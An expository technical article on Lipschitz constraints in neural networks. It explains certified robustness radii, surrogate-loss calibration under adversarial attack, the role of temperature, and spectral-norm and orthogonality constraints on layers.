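# Lipschitz constraints and surrogate losses for certified robustness and stable generalisation in neural networks

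## How sensitivity is measured and how a margin becomes a certificate

A Lipschitz constant bounds how far a function's output can move when its input moves. If the constant is 3, any two inputs one unit apart give outputs at most three units apart. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn, who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers constrain the Lipschitz constant of a neural network mainly to prove that a small disturbance of the input cannot change a prediction, and to get models that do about as well on new data as on their training data. Both aims also involve the loss, the function that training minimises. The error rate changes in jumps, so training minimises a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat,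 and much of the research is about how large the reduction is and what causes it.

Interest in the Lipschitz constant grew out of a security problem. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that a small, deliberate change to an input could let it evade a trained classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks. For every network and image they tried, an optimisation procedure found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. They called the changed images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, a single step that takes little computation and changes each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images made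 this way. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks kept weakening them. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, wanted a guarantee that would hold against any later attack, so they computed, for each input, a distance within which no perturbation can change the network's answer, and trained networks to increase that distance.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier here is a network that takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score (many papers say "logit") for each class. It predicts the class with the largest score. A final step called softmax often turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax doesn't change which class has the largest value, so we can ignore this step when proving a guarantee about the prediction.

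The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The correct label is unknown once a network is in use, so a certificate instead defines the margin as the highest score minus the second-highest.

Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. Changing each of 100 pixels by 0.1 gives a change of length 1 in the Euclidean norm and 0.1 in the maximum norm. From here on, lengths are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

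With a norm in place the definition is short. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. For a differentiable function with a single output, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give an equivalent reading: the constant is the greatest length that the function's gradient reaches anywhere.

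A classifier's predicted label changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless every input gets the same label. In papers, "Lipschitz classifier" means a classifier whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant.

### Three sensitivities

"Sensitivity" can refer to three separate things in this field, and a different tool acts on each.

| What changes | What responds | Tool that acts on it |
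|---|---|---|
| The input | The network's scores | Spectral norm constraints on the layers |
| The scores | The loss | A surrogate loss in place of the zero-one loss |
| The weights | The training loss | Gradient clipping |

The first and third rows describe different sensitivities of the same network and are easy to confuse. In a network with a single weight w = 0.5, a single input x = 100 and output w·x, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 0.5, while raising the weight by 1 raises it by 100. Capping w limits the first change but not the second.

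The zero-one loss in the second row is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Because it jumps when two scores cross, training needs a substitute. Gradient clipping, in the third row, works less directly than the entries next to it. It shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen threshold before the weights change, which makes the training step smaller but does not change how steep the loss is.

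### From one layer to a whole network

Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix W and add a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels in the difference between two outputs, so only W affects the layer's sensitivity. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W (its largest singular value), which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Simple nonlinear functions separate these linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has Lipschitz constant 1.

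The composition rule bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' constants. If the first layer has constant L₁ and the second L₂, two inputs at distance d are at most L₁·d apart after the first layer and at most L₂·L₁·d apart after the second, and the same argument applies to each later layer. If no layer's constant exceeds 1, neither does the network's, which is the idea behind the 1-Lipschitz networks of later sections.

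The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, while the bound exceeds one million. The bound is tight only when the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and in this example they never line up.

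Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, then the standard reference network for images, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000. With a bound that large, a lead of 10 for the top score guarantees the prediction only against input changes shorter than one hundred-thousandth, which is too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues also noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out.

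Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose the layer-by-layer bound is. In a small image network trained in the ordinary way, the bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the true constant. In the same architecture trained to keep its constant low and its margins wide, the ratio was 1.42. They estimated the true constant from the steepest gradients they could find, which may miss the steepest of all, so both ratios could be too high, but the difference between them is too large for this to explain. The results suggest that the product rule describes ordinary networks poorly and networks trained with the rule in mind fairly well.

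Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but this is NP-hard for neural networks in general (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*). In practice, people use an upper bound, because overestimating the constant only makes the guarantee smaller than it could be, while underestimating it can make the guarantee false.

### From a margin to a radius

The certificate can be derived from the Lipschitz constant and the margin in a few lines. Let the score vector be L-Lipschitz, let M be the top class's score minus a rival class's score, and let δ be the perturbation an attacker adds to the input.

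1. By the definition of L, the whole vector of scores moves by at most L·‖δ‖.
2. Write a for the change in the top score and b for the change in the rival's. These are two entries of the vector that moved, so a² + b² ≤ L²·‖δ‖².
3. The attacker does best if the top score falls and the rival's rises, in which case the lead shrinks by |a| + |b|.
4. Under the limit in step 2, |a| + |b| is greatest when the two are equal, each L·‖δ‖/√2. Their sum is then √2·L·‖δ‖.
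5. The lead after the attack is therefore at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The same argument holds for every rival, and the runner-up gives the smallest M, so it sets the radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form.

The √2 comes from step 4. The lead would close at a rate of L per unit of perturbation if only one of the two scores could move, and at 2L if both could move at full speed. The Euclidean norm limits the combined change in the two scores, so the lead closes fastest when each moves at about 0.71L, for a total of 1.41L. The maximum norm limits each score separately, so both can move at the full rate and the radius is M/(2L), with L also measured in that norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general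 formula. Because the radius depends on the norm, a certified radius means little unless its norm is stated.

For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives three classes the scores 2.1, 1.5 and 0.2. The margin is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, and the radius is 0.6/1.414, or 0.424. The formula is tight at the level of the scores, because lowering the top score by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 ties them at 1.8 and moves the score vector by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424. The third class doesn't affect the radius, since it trails the top class by 1.9 and would need a perturbation of at least 1.34 to tie with it.

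Often no real perturbation produces that particular movement. When the last layer is linear, the difference between two scores' rows of weights gives a tighter bound on how fast those scores can approach each other. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this bound in their experiments.

Scores have no fixed unit, so a wide margin alone is little evidence of robustness. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but it also multiplies L by ten, so the certified radius does not change. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. In an ordinary network, the margin is 10.2 but drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network classifies the photograph with a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin is at most about 0.34.

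### The benchmark radii

Papers on certified image classifiers usually report results at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1. The 255 comes from the way computers store images, with each colour value a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The 36 has an odder origin. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) already had results for attacks that shift every pixel by up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, and needed a Euclidean radius of similar size. It matched volumes, choosing the ball that fills about as much space as the cube of allowed pixel shifts, by way of the rough conversion

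Euclidean radius = √(d/π) × shift per pixel,

where d is the number of input values. For MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, a shift of 0.1 converts to 1.58. For CIFAR-10 the result was 36/255.

The formula gives that last figure only if d is 1,024, the number of pixel positions. Each position holds three colour values, so there are 3,072 inputs, and using that number for d gives about 62/255. The smallest benchmark radius is thus a loosely justified convention, and the next two are its double and triple.

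These distances are small changes to an image. A perturbation of length 36/255 could shift one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. At radius 1, an even spread shifts each value by between four and five steps. The radius in the worked example above, 0.424, is just over 108/255, which is 0.4235.

### What a certificate establishes

A network's certified robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least that radius. At radius zero it equals ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as the radius grows.

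Correctness has to be checked separately in the count because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, a large certified radius means that it will do the same for every image within that radius. Some definitions combine the two conditions. For example, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) sets the margin to zero for any misclassified input. This requires labels, which are available for a test set but not in deployment, where a certificate can only show stability.

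Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, 600 of those carry a certificate at the chosen radius, and the best available attack flips 100 of the 800. Certified robust accuracy is 60% and accuracy under attack is 70%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. A better attack could lower the upper figure and a tighter bound on L could raise the lower one, but neither figure can pass the true value. Chiron and colleagues state the general ordering, in which certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack.

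For ordinary networks, the certified radius and the size of the perturbation an attack needs can be so far apart that together they give almost no information about robustness. In a small unconstrained network trained by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97, about eighty times as large. Such a network may be fairly hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius in the same experiment rose to 1.02, and the perturbations the attack found were typically only 1.72 times the size of the certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that linear classifiers have an exact formula for the distance to the decision boundary, but may still have such tiny margins that their certificates are too small to matter.

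Formal verification can also give a guarantee by using a constraint solver to analyse the network, but the computation required grows steeply with network size. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Once L has been established, the Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass through the network and a division.

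## Theorems on the loss: why zero-one error needs a surrogate

A certificate turns a wide margin into a guarantee, but training must first produce the margin. Users care about the error rate, which is the average of the zero-one loss, but gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly.

### The jump at the decision boundary

With two classes, a network needs only one score f(x). It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The label y is also +1 or −1, and the margin is m = y·f(x). A tie, m = 0, counts as an error.

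The zero-one loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is 0 at a margin of 0.001 and 1 at a margin of −0.001, so it changes by 1 while the margin changes by 0.002, a ratio of 500. This ratio grows without bound as the two margins approach zero from opposite sides. The gradient of the loss is zero at every nonzero margin.

Gradient descent cannot make progress on the flat parts of the zero-one loss. The gradient with respect to a weight is the slope of the loss in the margin times the slope of the margin in the weight, and the first factor is zero whether the network gets every image wrong or every image right. Searching for the best classifier without gradients does not solve the problem either, because minimising the error on a sample directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk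 Bounds*.

If a network is L-Lipschitz in its input and the loss is K-Lipschitz in the scores, then a perturbation δ changes the loss by at most K·L·‖δ‖. The zero-one loss has no finite K because it jumps, so even a very small L gives no such bound. A certificate avoids this problem by using the known margin of one input, but the margins of unseen inputs are unknown. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for 1-Lipschitz functions on bounded inputs, the training loss converges to the test loss as the training set grows, provided the loss is Lipschitz. It also shows that the zero-one loss has no such guarantee, however large the training set. Generalisation proofs, which a later section covers, therefore often use the ramp loss.

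### How steep the replacements are

The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope of width γ:

ramp(m) = min(1, max(0, 1 − m/γ)).

The ramp loss is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above γ, and linear in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. A smaller γ brings it closer to the zero-one loss but makes the slope proportionally steeper. The ramp loss is still flat for negative margins, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient.

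The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative. Its slope is −1 or 0, so its constant is 1. The logistic loss at temperature t is log(1 + e^(−m/t)), and the size of its slope is

(1/t) · 1/(1 + e^(m/t)).

The second factor is always below 1 and approaches 1 for very negative margins, so the constant is 1/t. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by τ instead of dividing it by t, so their τ is 1/t.

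For more than two classes, the usual loss is softmax cross-entropy. Softmax converts the scores s into probabilities, with p_k equal to e^(s_k) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes, and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the vector p minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in the correct class's place and 0 elsewhere. The squared length of this gradient is

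(1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k² (sum over the wrong classes).

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, and a sum of squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum. The expression is therefore at most 2(1 − p_y)², which is below 2, so the gradient is shorter than √2. Its length approaches √2 when softmax gives nearly all the probability to a single wrong class. At temperature t the Lipschitz constant is √2/t. The √2 has the same origin as the one in the certificate formula.

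The hinge constant of 1 is per unit of margin, while the cross-entropy constant of √2 is per unit of movement in the score vector, so the two are not directly comparable. When the margin is the difference of two scores, it can change by up to √2 per unit of movement in the score vector, so hinge also has constant √2 with respect to the scores.

To compare the losses, take the earlier three-class example, with scores 2.1, 1.5 and 0.2 and the first class correct. Suppose a perturbation moves the scores to 1.7, 1.9 and 0.2. The margin falls from 0.6 to −0.2, and the score vector moves by 0.566. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the perturbation must have length at least 0.566.

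| Loss | Lipschitz constant | Before | After | Rise | Largest rise the constant allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Ramp, γ = 0.5 | 1/γ in the margin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Hinge | 1 in the margin | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logistic, t = 1 | 1/t in the margin | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Softmax cross-entropy, t = 1 | √2/t in the scores | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
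| Squared, (1 − m)² | none over all margins | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.28 | no limit |

The squared loss is smooth, but it becomes steeper without limit as the margin moves away from 1. It has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded range of margins, such as 22 for margins between −10 and 10.

Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the scores but not in the probabilities. The loss rises by 2.3 when p_y drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and by the same amount when p_y drops from 0.0001 to 0.00001, although the second drop is one hundred times smaller. The loss is still Lipschitz in the scores because, under softmax, the scores must change by about 2.3 to make a small probability ten times smaller.

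### What a small surrogate loss guarantees

Training on a surrogate is only useful if a low surrogate loss leads to few errors. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when it does. Suppose that a certain input carries the label +1 with probability 0.8. Predicting +1 is wrong 20% of the time and predicting −1 is wrong 80% of the time, so the wrong choice costs 0.6 in extra error. The average hinge loss at this input is

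0.8 · max(0, 1 − f) + 0.2 · max(0, 1 + f),

which is lowest at f = 1, where it equals 0.4. Among scores with the wrong sign (or zero) the lowest value is 1, at f = 0. Choosing the wrong sign therefore costs at least 0.6 in hinge loss. For the logistic loss with t = 1 the two minima are 0.500 and 0.693, a difference of 0.193.

A loss is *calibrated* if this difference is positive whenever the label's probability is not one half. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its derivative there is negative. The hinge and logistic losses are calibrated.

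Bartlett and colleagues turned this comparison at a single input into an inequality for a whole classifier:

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss.

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could reach. ψ(θ) is the least extra surrogate loss that comes with extra error θ, worked out as in the example above. For hinge, ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss,

ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) log(1 − θ),

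which is at least θ²/2. A classifier whose average hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore has an error rate at most 2 percentage points above the best possible. With an excess logistic loss of 0.02, the guarantee is only about 20 points, and getting it down to 2 points requires an excess of 0.0002. No general inequality of this form can do better, because for every value of θ there are distributions that come arbitrarily close to equality.

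Both losses have Lipschitz constant 1 here, so the difference comes from their shapes. When the two labels are almost equally likely, the average logistic loss curves gently around a minimum near zero, so a score with the wrong sign can have nearly the minimum loss. The average hinge loss is a straight line between scores of −1 and 1, with its minimum at one end. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that the square-root relation holds for smooth margin losses in general. The difference doesn't show that hinge loss trains better networks, since an excess loss of 0.02 may be much harder to reach with one loss than with the other.

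These inequalities compare a classifier with the best of all functions, which no real network class contains. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved bounds that compare it with the best member of its own class. If a classifier's average cross-entropy exceeds the lowest in its class by ε, its error rate exceeds the lowest in the class by at most √(2ε), plus a correction for the minimizability gap. This gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that any single member of the class can reach and the average we would get by picking the best member separately for each input. It vanishes if the class contains every function. The square-root bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, whereas the bound for the related loss 1 − p_y is linear in ε but multiplied by the number of labels.

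For Lipschitz-constrained networks, the gap can account for most of the bound. In one example, two equally likely inputs are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The best 1-Lipschitz function is f(x) = x, which has an average logistic loss of 0.313 at t = 1. Choosing a different function for each input could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap is 0.313. The two-class version of the bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 75%, even though f makes no errors. At t = 0.1 the gap shrinks to 0.00005 and the bound to under 1%.

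The 2023 theorem also assumes that the hypothesis class can produce any score at any input. Zhong criticises recent multi-class bounds for cross-entropy and extends the theory to the more realistic case of hypothesis classes with bounded scores.

### Why the guarantee fails for error under attack

Robust training instead aims to reduce error under attack at radius r, which counts an input as wrong if any perturbation of length up to r makes the prediction wrong. Like the ordinary error rate, this error changes in jumps, so it also needs a surrogate, usually the largest value of a convex loss within the radius.

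Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this target when the model is linear. The problem arises at inputs where both labels are equally likely. For any convex loss φ, the average of φ(f) and φ(−f) is at least φ(0), so a score of zero always minimises the average loss at such an input. This is harmless without an attacker, because either prediction is wrong half the time. But an attacker can change the sign of a zero score with a tiny perturbation and make the classifier wrong whatever the label, whereas a confident prediction in either direction would be wrong only half the time.

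The logistic loss at t = 1 and the error under attack at a small radius rank scores of 0 and 2 in opposite orders. Raising the score from 0 to 2 increases the average loss from 0.69 to 1.13 but reduces the error from 100% to 50%.

In an illustration with linear classifiers, Bao and colleagues compared a hinge loss and a ramp loss, both shifted to require a larger margin. The ramp loss left 1.2% of the points within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% for the hinge loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors.

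Later work removed the restriction to linear models. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result to neural networks with one hidden layer and to the worst-case convex losses used in practice. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proved it for the class of all functions and under a weaker definition of calibration, which makes the negative result stronger. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) gave a proof only a few lines long, which also rules out two well-known non-convex losses, the sigmoid and a symmetric version of the ramp. For these, φ(f) + φ(−f) is constant, so a score of zero is still among the minimisers.

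Adding an offset makes non-convex losses of this kind calibrated for error under attack, as Meunier and colleagues proved. For example, the sigmoid loss with an offset of 1 is 1/(1 + e^(m−1)). At an evenly split input, its average is 0.73 at a score of zero and approaches 0.5 for large scores of either sign, so zero is no longer a minimiser. An offset does not make a convex loss calibrated, because a shifted convex function is still convex.

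Calibration, however, concerns one input at a time. Training requires *consistency*, meaning that driving the average surrogate loss over the whole distribution to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. In ordinary classification with no limit on the model, the two properties are equivalent because the score at each input can be chosen separately. This equivalence fails under attack because whether an input counts as an error also depends on the scores at nearby inputs.

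Bao and colleagues stated in 2020 that calibration was sufficient for consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved this by constructing a distribution on a disc in which a straight line determines the labels and lopsided random noise flips some of them. The line is still the best linear classifier under attack, but minimising any continuous margin loss gives a line far from it. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim and corrected their definition of calibration in a corrigendum. Their theorem about convex losses still holds, with small changes to the proof.

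Researchers also disagree about how to treat ties, where the score is exactly zero. Bao's and Awasthi's papers count a tie as an error for both labels, the convention used at the start of this section. Meunier and colleagues object that no convex loss is then consistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical theory, so they assign a score of zero to one of the classes. The main result, that convex losses fail under attack, holds under either convention.

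All the counterexamples rely on inputs whose labels are uncertain. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier can reach zero error under attack, every margin loss calibrated in the ordinary sense, including hinge and logistic, is also consistent under attack. Bao and colleagues proved a related exception, that convex losses can be calibrated when the labels are never close to evenly split. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated, which would put these datasets near the case where zero error under attack is possible. Meunier and colleagues' result concerns the class of all functions and unlimited data, though, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

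Meunier and colleagues left open whether their shifted losses are consistent in general. Zhong's thesis adds a quantitative version of the negative result, showing that under mild assumptions worst-case convex losses have no useful bound of the kind Mao and colleagues proved. But Zhong derives such bounds for the ramp loss.

The same problem arises in training for certificates. A 1-Lipschitz network with a single score has a certified radius of |f(x)|, without the √2 because only one score can change. An input counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius r only if y·f(x) is at least r, so the corresponding error is the zero-one loss shifted by r. When an input's two labels are equally likely, a convex loss again has a minimum at f(x) = 0, where the certified radius is zero.

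### Cross-entropy without a constraint

The two-point example above shows what happens to an ordinary network. Béthune and colleagues use the same data with a linear model, f(x) = w·x. Any positive w classifies both points correctly, so accuracy cannot improve further. The logistic loss still falls as w grows, from 0.313 at w = 1 to 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10, but it does not reach zero at any finite w. No w minimises the loss, so training can keep increasing the weight.

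The certified radius stays at 1 throughout, since rescaling the scores does not change it.

Béthune and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a sequence of ordinary networks drives the cross-entropy to zero on a training set with at least two different labels, its Lipschitz constants grow to infinity. The loss approaches zero only if the margins grow without limit, so the scores of two differently labelled inputs move arbitrarily far apart while the inputs stay fixed. At least one weight matrix must also grow without limit, and the predicted probabilities all approach 0 or 1, so they no longer indicate the network's confidence.

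A real training run stops long before the weights reach infinity. The gradient shrinks with the loss, which slows their growth. Béthune and colleagues argue that this slowdown and the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic have kept the problem mostly unnoticed. They still observed it in a small network trained on MNIST, where the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

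A 1-Lipschitz constraint removes this problem. The scores of two inputs at distance d can then differ by at most d, so margins cannot grow forever, and Béthune and colleagues proved that some 1-Lipschitz function attains the minimum. In the two-point example, that function is f(x) = x. Hinge loss stops increasing the margins even without a constraint, because it is zero once every margin reaches 1, but in an ordinary network a margin of 1 may correspond to a tiny distance in input space.

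### The two limits of temperature

The attained minimum depends on the temperature t. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by t gives the same loss as training a network with Lipschitz constant up to 1/t at temperature 1. In an unconstrained network, the weights can grow to undo any choice of t, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents this, so t affects what the network learns.

As t approaches zero, the allowed Lipschitz constant 1/t grows and the constraint hardly binds. The minimiser then approaches the minimiser of the unconstrained logistic loss, which has the same sign as the best classifier because the loss is calibrated. In this sense, minimising the loss with a small t approximates minimising the zero-one error. The loss itself still differs from the zero-one loss, because it grows roughly as |m|/t for a wrong prediction.

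For large t, the loss is nearly a straight line over the range of margins that a 1-Lipschitz network can produce:

log(1 + e^(−m/t)) ≈ log 2 − m/(2t).

Minimising the negative of the average margin maximises the average margin. In a 1-Lipschitz network with one score, the size of the margin is the certified radius, so this also maximises the mean certificate, with wrong predictions counted as negative. When the two classes are equally common, the largest achievable average margin is half the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least average distance we would have to move one class's inputs to match the distribution of the other's. Béthune and colleagues call the function that achieves this maximum the Wasserstein classifier.

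A small example shows how the two limits can conflict. Eight inputs lie on a line, with three positives at 0, one negative at 1, one positive at 2 and three negatives at 3. The best 1-Lipschitz function at each temperature gives these scores.

| Temperature | Scores at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Errors | Mean certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 1.50, 0.50, −0.50, −1.50 | 2 of 8 | 1.00 |
| t = 1 | 1.39, 0.39, −0.39, −1.39 | 2 of 8 | 0.95 |
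| t = 0.2 | 0.62, −0.38, 0.38, −0.62 | 0 of 8 | 0.56 |
| t → 0 | 0.50, −0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 0 of 8 | 0.50 |

At high temperature the function slopes steadily down from the large positive group to the large negative group and misclassifies the two inputs in between. At low temperature it zigzags to classify them correctly, which limits every certificate to half the distance between neighbours. No 1-Lipschitz function that classifies all eight inputs correctly can have a mean certificate above 0.75. Part of the trade-off between accuracy and certificate size therefore comes from where the inputs lie, and no choice of loss can remove it.

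The Wasserstein classifier can have a much higher error rate than in this example. Béthune and colleagues proved that there are pairs of classes with no overlap for which every Wasserstein classifier has an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%. When the classes are balanced, its threshold is also undetermined, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the average margin unchanged. Béthune and colleagues also trained networks on data from several Gaussian clusters. Those trained at high temperature ignored a cluster with 10% of the weight, while those trained at low temperature fitted it.

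Common software sets t to 1 by default. Béthune and colleagues blame this default for part of the low accuracy others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. A later section covers the experiments that tune the temperature and the offset.

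## Layers with a proven bound: spectral norm constraints

The results so far on 1-Lipschitz networks assume that the constraint holds. Building such a network means keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1 while training updates the weights thousands of times. This requires a fast way to compute the norm and a mechanism to limit it.

### Computing the norm

Power iteration is the usual way to estimate the spectral norm of W. It starts from a vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ (W with rows and columns swapped), rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round strengthens the part of v that lies along the direction W stretches most. The estimate is the length of Wv.

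Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and start from v = (1, 0).

1. Wv = (3, 4), which has length 5. This is the first estimate.
2. Wᵀ(3, 4) = (25, 20), which rescales to (0.781, 0.625).
3. W times this vector is (2.34, 6.25), which has length 6.67. This is the second estimate.

One more round gives 6.7077, and the true value is √45, or 6.7082. The estimates approach it from below because each is the stretch along one direction, and the spectral norm is the greatest stretch along any direction. Dividing W by the first estimate would leave a matrix of norm 1.34 instead of 1. A low estimate makes every certificate too large, and a later section covers the errors this has caused.

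The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values. Here they are 6.71 and 2.24, so the unwanted part of v shrinks ninefold in each round relative to the rest. If they were nearly equal, it would hardly shrink. The starting vector can also matter. W stretches (1, 1) most, and a start at right angles to it, such as (1, −1), would give an estimate of 2.24 in every round instead of 6.71. A random start almost surely avoids this.

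Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a way to get an upper bound on the spectral norm that holds even if the computation stops early. It multiplies matrices together, rather than a matrix and a vector, and approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For W, the Frobenius norm is 7.07, the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is 6.73, and one more squaring gives 6.7083.

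### Why orthogonal weights are the usual target

Setting a matrix's spectral norm to 1 fixes only its largest singular value. Dividing the example matrix by 6.71 leaves singular values of 1 and 0.33. In a stack of such layers the product bound is 1, but the true constant may be far lower unless the directions that each layer stretches most line up, and the certified radius is then smaller than it could be. The small singular values also hurt training, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each Wᵀ, and a component that falls in the weak direction of ten layers in a row shrinks by a factor of about 59,000.

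Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Its singular values are then all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the layers need no alignment for the bound to be tight. Backpropagation through the weights also preserves the gradient's length, though activation functions can still shrink it, as the next section discusses. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), even layers that are not required to have orthogonal weights end up close to orthogonal when trained for certified robustness.

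### Adding a penalty to the training loss

In Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, training adds a term to the loss for each weight matrix. Brau and colleagues write it as

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

with the Frobenius norm, and β sets its strength. The term is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. It equals β/2 times the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ, so it pushes the small ones up as well as the large ones down. A gradient step on this term alone, with β and the step size both one half, is

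W ← W(3I − WᵀW)/2,

which Brau and colleagues identify as an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding a nearby orthogonal matrix. Each singular value σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. A value of 6.71 would blow up instead, so W has to be scaled down first.

During training this term competes with the classification loss, and running the algorithm to convergence after every update would take too much computation. The trained weight matrices are therefore only approximately orthogonal. Even if each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of just 1.01, the product of the norms is 1.64, so certifying the network requires measuring the norms after training.

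Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, add λ times the product of the layers' spectral norms to the data loss, so training penalises the same bound that the certificate uses. They trace the looseness of this product bound to dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weights. The outer neuron in ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is dead, so the function is zero for every x, yet its product bound is one million. Biases, the fixed vectors that layers add, can make neurons cancel, as in sin(x) + sin(x + π) = 0, but the product bound does not depend on them. Ill-conditioned weights stretch some directions much more than others, and the next layer may undo the stretch, as with the doubling and halving layers of the first section.

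One theorem addresses ill-conditioned weights in networks without activation functions. If several square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their spectral norms reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. In this case, minimising the product bound makes it equal to the network's true Lipschitz constant.

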